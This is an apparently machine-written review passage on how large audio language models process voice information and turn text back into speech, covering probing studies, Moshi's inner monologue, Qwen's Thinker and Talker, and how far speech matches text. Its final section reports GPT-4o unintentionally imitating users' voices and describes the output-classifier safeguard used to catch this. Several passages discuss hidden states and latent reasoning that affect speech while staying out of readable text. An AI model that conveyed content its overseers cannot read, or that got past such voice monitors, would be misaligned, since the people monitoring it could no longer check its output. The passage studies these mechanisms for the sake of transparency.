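In *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, Chen, Huang and Lee (2026) tested the same attributes with activation patching. They replaced the recording with silence instead of adding noise, then copied hidden states at the prompt's positions from the run with sound into the silent run. They measured the recovery rate, which is the share of the lost probability that a patch restores.

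In Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, patching the whole prompt at an early layer recovered almost nothing. Recovery rose sharply somewhere between layers 18 and 31, roughly where Yang and colleagues place the critical layers. In two DeSTA models, recovery rose gradually and levelled off after layer 15. In Voxtral, it rose even earlier for emotion and gender. So models with similar abilities can move information about a voice into the prompt at quite different depths.

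Patching the last position before the answer gave the highest recovery of any single position. Chen and colleagues call this position a bottleneck, but some of the effect is unavoidable because the model computes the answer from that position's final state. The smaller effects at the listed options are more informative. In the Qwen models, patching the middle layers at an animal's name restored part of the answer, which suggests that reading an option can trigger a check of the audio for it. The researchers kept only recordings that the models classified correctly, so their results can't show where the information is lost when the models fail.

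### What the recording adds to its words

A model that can detect emotion may still follow the words when they conflict with the tone of voice. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) introduced the LISTEN benchmark, which separates emotion in the words from emotion in the voice and compares models' answers when they are given text, audio or both. Models often chose the emotion the words suggested, even when the tone indicated a different one.

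One result seems to contradict this. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* reports that on 2,420 reasoning questions from MMSU, a benchmark in which stress, pauses or emotion can matter, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher with speech than with a text-only prompt, and MiniCPM-o scored 26.9 points higher.

Formatting explains part of Qwen2.5-Omni's advantage, because 257 of its answers to the text-only prompts had no readable option, compared with one of its answers to speech. Even if all 257 were counted as correct, a gap of about 24 points would remain. MiniCPM-o had only four such answers.

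However, the tasks with the largest gaps mostly depend on words. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 100% from speech and 22.7% from text when choosing how a passage continues. When reasoning about a dialogue, it scored 83.3% from speech and 32.5% from text. A language model given the words should do far better than these text scores. The most likely explanation is that the text-only prompts left out what the speaker said. If so, the 34.3-point gap measures the value of the whole recording, including the words.

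Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, kept the words constant. They tested 19 open models and Gemini 3.1 Pro on tasks from six benchmarks, including MMSU, and calculated two gains:

S = accuracy with the recording − accuracy with a synthetic reading of its transcript

H = accuracy with transcript and recording − accuracy with the transcript alone

S partly reflects differences between natural and synthetic speech, and H partly reflects how well a model combines text with audio, so a result that appears in both is more convincing. "Whole recording" below covers properties such as emotion, accent and speaker, and "within recording" covers questions such as which word the speaker stressed.

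| Model | Whole recording: accuracy | S | H | Within recording: accuracy | S | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 open models | 46.7% | 9.8 | 8.0 | 33.5% | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 56.7% | 18.3 | 14.9 | 34.0% | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.3% | 27.7 | 23.8 | 75.4% | 26.4 | 22.6 |

The sound helps Qwen2.5-Omni with emotion and similar properties, but hardly at all with stress and intonation. Gemini's scores show that the recordings contain much more usable information than the open models extract. On tasks that need only the words, both gains were close to zero on average, as expected.

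### Words without a meaning

Another way to limit the influence of words is to use invented ones. People tend to hear "bouba" as rounded and "kiki" as pointed. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing Like Humans?*, played 536 recordings of invented words to eight models, which rated how rounded and how pointed each one sounded. The best model, Qwen3-Omni, had a correlation of 0.47 with human ratings, compared with a ceiling of 0.84 set by how consistent the human ratings are. Three models showed no significant correlation.

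The main acoustic cue for people was spectral tilt, the balance of energy between low and high frequencies. Differences in spectral tilt between words correlated at 0.43 with differences in human ratings, but at no more than 0.06 with differences in any model's ratings.

A simpler test with only "bouba" and "kiki" can easily make a model appear sensitive to sound. MiniCPM-o called "bouba" rounded 90% of the time, but also called "kiki" rounded 84% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash matched both words to the right shapes every time, but its ratings of the invented words correlated with people's at only 0.39. Tsai and colleagues suspect that it had learned the two famous words in training.

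Even the 0.47 may overstate how well Qwen3-Omni uses sound. If the model transcribes the audio internally, it could rate "kiki" as pointed from the consonants and vowels in the transcript, as a text model might from the spelling. Giving the models the written words would test this. The study also provides little evidence about tone of voice, because a single speaker recorded all 536 words with flat intonation.

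### Readable but missing from the answer

A model that makes little use of the sound often still keeps the information. Jo and colleagues found that a model can fail to name attributes that a probe can still recover from its last layer. For emotion, the gap between the probe's score and that of the model's answers depends on the test. With the larger Whisper, the encoder probe scored 59% on CREMA-D, another collection of emotional speech, while the answers scored 28%. This gap is much wider than the one on IEMOCAP.

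Peng and colleagues found similar gaps in Qwen2.5-Omni and in Gemma-4 12B, which takes in slices of the waveform without an audio encoder. In one test, they joined two utterances by the same speaker and asked which had the higher pitch. A probe at layer 4 of Gemma was right 97.9% of the time, while Gemma's own answers were right 49.4% of the time, no better than guessing. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a probe at layer 2 was right 88.0% of the time and the model's answers 54.3%. The comparison favours the probe, because it was given the boundary between the utterances and the model had to find it.

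Gemma's readings of pitch, emotion, gender and accent all became less accurate between layers 10 and 25. But this decline doesn't explain every failure. A probe at the last layer was still 96.2% accurate at identifying which word a speaker had drawn out, while only 37.1% of the model's answers were right.

This may settle an apparent disagreement about where the problem lies. Jo and colleagues blame the output layer, because retraining a few of its rows recovered much of the lost accuracy. *VocalGrad* reports that this kind of retraining works well for properties that are still present at the end of the model, such as volume. For pitch and speaking speed, the earlier layers have to change as well.

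Peng and colleagues trained small adapters in those layers (10 to 25 of Gemma and 2 to 11 of Qwen2.5-Omni) on 219 hours of audio with questions about how it sounded. An extra term in the loss kept the answers to questions about content close to the original ones. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on stress, intonation and similar tasks rose from 34.0% to 78.4%, slightly above Gemini's, and Gemma's rose from 35.4% to 66.2%. Accuracy on tasks about the words changed by less than a point. Without the extra term, it fell by 5.6 points in Qwen2.5-Omni and 10.5 in Gemma.

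The training questions had the same formats as the test questions, so the models might have improved only by learning how to answer them. To check, the researchers turned the adapters on only at the audio positions. This kept 57% of the gain on stress and intonation tasks in Gemma and 33% in Qwen2.5-Omni. Better processing of the sound therefore accounts for much of the improvement in Gemma, while Qwen2.5-Omni needed changes at both the audio and text positions.

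Without training, interventions inside the language model seem to help less than interventions in the audio encoder. *Enhancing How Large Audio-Language Models Hear* (2026) strengthened selected neurons in the audio encoders of three models, which improved their answers about voices. Similar changes inside the language model altered the answers but made them little or no more accurate.

### One sentence, spoken two ways

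Suppose a researcher plays a model two recordings of a friend saying "I loved the ending" after a film, and asks whether the speaker liked the ending. The friend is sincere in the first and sarcastic in the second, with a flat pitch and a drawn-out "loved".

| Measurement | Sincere | Sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens at the speech positions | I, loved, the, ending | I, loved, the, ending |
| Probe for pitch movement on "loved" | Large | Small |
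| Probe for the length of "loved" | 0.3 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| Answer | Yes | Yes |

Anyone who reads only the internal text will conclude that the speaker liked the film both times. The probes show that the model represents the difference, but its identical answers suggest that it doesn't use it. If the second answer were "no", the internal text could still be the same, and the reader couldn't tell why the model had answered differently.

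Real models are close to the first case. In Billa's test of sarcasm detection on 690 television clips, Qwen2-Audio scored 52.8%, Ultravox 57.7%, and the cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B 60.0%. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash did clearly better than the cascade, with 68.1%.

Pairs like this would also make a good causal test. Because the words are identical, copying hidden states from the sincere run into the sarcastic one changes only the delivery, so any change in the answer must come from how the speaker said the sentence. The drawn-out "loved" takes up more positions, so a researcher would first have to match the recordings' timing, or copy only the states at the written question. Billa also suggests training on such pairs, with a penalty when a model represents both recordings the same way.

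## How the model gets from text back to speech

To answer aloud, a speech language model has to choose a voice, a pace and which words to stress, as well as the words themselves. Cui and colleagues describe a progression through three designs. Early models generated only speech tokens, without writing any text. Later ones wrote text before the speech, and many recent ones use a separate component to generate the speech.

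### Speech tokens without text

In the simplest design, the model predicts each speech token from the ones before it, and a decoder turns the tokens into sound. None of this output is readable text, but an observer can look for words by running a speech recogniser on the finished audio or by applying the logit lens to the middle layers, before the last layers return to speech tokens. Sternberg and colleagues tested the lens on speech that the model received, so it's unclear how many words it would reveal in speech that the model generates. Agreement between speech and text isn't defined in this design, because the model writes no text.

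The main weakness of this design is the coherence of what the models say. *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models* (2026) compares speech-only, text-only and speech-text models trained on matched data. It scores the coherence of the generated speech by transcribing it and rating the transcripts with a separate language model. Training on speech and text together made the speech substantially more coherent and closed much of the gap between the speech-only model and larger ones. These models generate continuous acoustic features instead of discrete tokens, so the result is about the value of training on text, whatever the speech format.

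### Moshi's inner monologue

Moshi, which the Kyutai lab released in 2024, is a full-duplex model, meaning that it can listen and speak at the same time. It also writes down its own words as it speaks. The paper that introduced it, *Moshi* (2024), uses the name "inner monologue" for this text. The model takes one step for each of Mimi's 80-millisecond slices, or 12.5 steps a second. Each step has three parts:

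1. A large transformer processes all earlier tokens (the user's audio, Moshi's audio and Moshi's text) and outputs a vector z.
2. A linear layer chooses one text token from z.
3. A small transformer chooses the eight Mimi tokens for Moshi's audio one by one, using z, the text token and the audio tokens it has already chosen.

Most steps have no new text. The model fills them with a padding token, and marks the end of the padding just before the next word. In English conversation, about 65% of the text positions are padding. An invented example:

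| Step | Text token | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | end of padding | silence |
| 2 | Lis | "Lisbon" begins |
| 3 | bon | "Lisbon" continues |
| 4 | padding | "Lisbon" continues |
| 5 | end of padding | "Lisbon" ends |
| 6 | is | "is" begins |

The text is only slightly ahead of the speech. In this example, the model has already chosen the first speech token of "Lisbon" by the time it writes "bon".

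Even so, the text helps a great deal. The table shows the percentage of spoken questions answered correctly. It also includes Helium, the text model that Moshi started from, which answered the same questions in writing.

| Model | Web Questions | Llama Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi without inner monologue | 9.2 | 21.0 | 7.3 |
| Moshi with inner monologue | 26.6 | 62.3 | 22.8 |
| Helium, in writing | 32.3 | 75.0 | 56.4 |

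Accuracy roughly triples, though the model has to generate 17 tokens per step instead of 16. The remaining gap is largest on TriviaQA, where Moshi did poorly on multi-sentence questions, which were rare in its conversational training data.

An observer can read Moshi's words and see roughly when each one begins. But the small transformer receives z as well as the text token, so anything in z can affect the pitch, stress or voice without showing up in the text. The user's side of the conversation has no text, because the developers thought it would be hard to transcribe in real time.

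Whether the speech follows the text depends partly on which comes first. Kyutai trained a separate version of Moshi with the text two seconds ahead of the audio. When the researchers forced its text tokens to match a given sentence, it worked as a speech synthesiser, with a word error rate of 4.7%. With the audio two seconds ahead, the same method produced a speech recogniser. Moshi itself has no such delay, so it chooses text and sound in the same step. Forcing the end-of-padding token makes it start talking immediately, which shows that the text stream affects when it speaks. There seems to be no published test that changes a word in Moshi's text during a conversation and checks whether the spoken word changes too, and no published figure for how often its speech differs from its text.

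### Newer ways of aligning the text

Some recent models keep Moshi's arrangement. *Human-1 by Josh Talks* (2026) adapts it to Hindi and leaves Mimi unchanged. The developers had to replace the text tokenizer and train the text embeddings from scratch, because a model with an inner monologue must be able to generate text in any language it speaks.

Other models have dropped word-by-word timing. *FLM-Audio* (2025) argues that breaking up sentences with padding weakens the language model. Its model writes each sentence without gaps, starting up to about two tokens before the speech, and then waits for the speech to finish. *CharDuplex* (2026), which builds on GLM-4-Voice, similarly aligns text and speech only by turn. This gives an observer more warning of what the model is about to say, but the text no longer shows when each word is spoken. If the user interrupts, the text may also contain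 words that nobody heard.

*TASTE2* (2026) avoids that problem by pairing every text token with one continuous vector that describes its sound. After an interruption, the system can cut the text at the last word the user heard. The vectors add no length to the text sequence. The model kept 98.2% of its text accuracy, compared with 29.7% to 83.1% for interleaved systems. All the words are readable as text, while the voice and delivery are in the vectors.

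A model can speak at the wrong time even when its words are fine. *Causal Analysis and Mitigation of Spurious Onsets in Full-Duplex Speech LLMs* (2026) studies models that start speaking when they shouldn't. It tests whether a start depends on the user by comparing the model's next-token probabilities when it hears the real user audio with those when it hears silence. Moshi's text stream would show when such a start happened, but not its cause.

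### A separate speech generator

In the Qwen Omni models, a component called the Thinker generates the answer as text, and a smaller one called the Talker converts it to speech. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the Talker receives both the Thinker's text and the Thinker's hidden states. An observer can read the whole answer, but the hidden states may also influence how it is spoken, and possibly which words are spoken.

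The Talker in the open-weight Qwen3-Omni no longer receives the Thinker's hidden states for text because, according to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), text tokens and their embeddings contain equivalent information. That is true of the input embeddings, but a hidden state from a later layer also reflects context, such as whether "read" is in the past tense, which the Talker must now infer from the text.

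The advantage is that other software can intervene between the two models. A safety filter, for example, can rewrite the answer before the Talker speaks it. The Talker still receives features of the user's audio and video, partly to preserve a speaker's timbre and rhythm when translating, so the user's voice can influence the spoken answer without passing through the text. The report doesn't measure how reliably the Talker speaks an edited text.

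Qwen3.5-Omni, which Alibaba offers through an API, puts the Talker's text and speech tokens into one interleaved sequence. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gives the rule for mixing them, which applies at every point in the sequence:

speech tokens so far / text tokens so far ≤ all speech tokens / all text tokens

If an answer has 10 text tokens and 40 speech tokens, the Talker can produce at most 12 speech tokens before the fourth text token. The rule keeps the speech from running far ahead of the text, though it doesn't tie each word to its sound. The developers introduced it to reduce skipped words, mispronunciations and misread numbers.

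*Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) describes the newest model in the family, which keeps the Thinker and Talker, but the model's published audio results cover only written answers. *XBot-Omni* (2026) uses the Talker from Qwen3.5-Omni for robots and passes the Talker's hidden states to a third component that controls movement. A robot's gestures can then depend on states that appear in neither the text nor the sound.

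Full-duplex models can also have a separate speech generator. *The Silent Thought* (2026) describes the typical design, in which the language model outputs silence tokens while the user speaks. The paper proposes using this time for latent reasoning, which happens in hidden states instead of words. That might improve the answers, but an observer couldn't read the reasoning.

### How often the speech departs from the text

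The usual test is to transcribe the model's speech with a recogniser and compare the transcript with the text the model wrote. *TELEVAL* (2025), a benchmark of spoken conversation in Chinese, does this for 12 models. Agreement is 100% minus the error rate. The table shows eight of the models, with an automatic rating of sound quality and a score for whether the voice expresses a suitable emotion.

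| Model | Agreement with text | Sound quality | Suitable emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 98.8% | 3.46 | 51.7% |
| LLaMA-Omni2 | 98.2% | 3.49 | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 98.1% | 3.46 | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 97.9% | 3.48 | 48.3% |
| Kimi-Audio | 96.7% | 3.40 | 46.3% |
| GLM-4-Voice | 94.5% | 3.38 | 34.3% |
| SpeechGPT-2.0-preview | 83.3% | 2.45 | 27.8% |
| MiMo-Audio | 31.6% | 1.80 | 26.7% |

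At the top of the table, most of the disagreement could come from the recogniser. When Shi and colleagues ran Whisper on human recordings of known English sentences, it got 2.1% of the words wrong. The *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026), which describes a small open model with a Thinker and a Talker, also points out that a correctly spoken numeral counts as an error if the recogniser spells it out.

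That explanation can't account for a score as low as MiMo-Audio's. MiMo-Audio also had the worst sound quality, so much of its speech may have been unintelligible. *TELEVAL* made every open model pick its most probable token at each step, which can make a speech generator repeat itself over and over, so MiMo-Audio might do better with ordinary sampling.

An average of 98% can also hide serious errors. If a model writes "do not take a second dose" and the speech drops "not", only one word in six is wrong, but the instruction is reversed. *VocalBench-zh* (2025) reports that many models' speech matches their text well in short answers, but several get notably worse in long ones, repeating phrases, leaving parts out or stopping too early.

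Speech can also continue after the text has ended. Shi and colleagues trained two versions of a speech synthesizer that receives text and generates speech in alternating chunks. The version with fixed-size chunks had a word error rate of 7.7%, while the version that ended each speech chunk where its words ended had a rate of 3.5%. More than half the words were wrong in 39 of the fixed-size version's outputs, and 29 of those outputs continued after the text was finished, with extra speech that someone reading the text would have missed.

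The text and speech may agree because both come from the same hidden state, so high agreement doesn't prove that the text controls the speech. To test this, researchers could replace "Paris" with "Rome" in the text, leave the hidden states unchanged and transcribe what the model says. In Qwen3-Omni, the speech should change, because the Talker gets the answer's words from the text. In Moshi and Qwen2.5-Omni, the hidden state could still make "Paris" more likely.

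The last column of the table shows that the match between a model's speech and its text is a poor guide to delivery. GPT-4o Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni differ by less than a point in how well their speech matches their text, but Qwen2.5-Omni's voice scored twice as high for suitable emotion.

### When GPT-4o imitated the user

A model can speak the right words in the wrong voice. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that in rare cases during testing, the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. The Decoder's *GPT-4o's unexpected party trick* describes the model continuing a sentence in a voice like the user's. A transcript would show an ordinary answer, and OpenAI lists unexpected voices, background noise and sound effects among the things that text doesn't capture.

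The system card doesn't explain the cause. One possibility is that a model trained to continue audio will sometimes continue in the voice in its input, much as a text model continues in the style of its prompt.

OpenAI described two main safeguards. It trained the model on answers in preset voices, and it used a separate classifier to check the audio during the conversation and block the output if the voice didn't match the chosen one. In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so about one alarm in 25 was false in English and one in 20 in other languages. Imitation is rare in ordinary use, so a larger share of alarms would probably be false there than in a test with many examples of it.

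Kyutai tested how well its speech model, Moshi, keeps its own voice during a conversation. It generated 100 hours of conversation between Moshi and a synthetic speaker, then used a speaker-recognition model to compare each of Moshi's segments with an early sample of each voice. In 133 of 10,382 segments, or 1.3%, Moshi sounded more like the other speaker than like itself. The rate didn't rise as conversations went on. Some of these segments may not have been convincing imitations, since a segment could be closer to the other speaker's sample without closely resembling either one. Moshi relied only on training with a consistent voice in this test, with no classifier checking its output.

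OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers the company's newer full-duplex voice models. Testers tried to get the models to impersonate people, without any safeguards outside the model, and found that the models followed OpenAI's policy on voice cloning and impersonation by default. The card gives no rates for this and no updated figures for a voice classifier, but it says the system checks inputs and outputs during the conversation and can interrupt an answer or end the call.

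Other developers have made different choices about copying voices. Qwen3.5-Omni offers voice copying as a feature, and its Talker can take a voice sample as part of its instructions. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) describes Audex, a model that could follow a voice sample at an intermediate stage of training. Later training removed this ability and left the model with a fixed voice.
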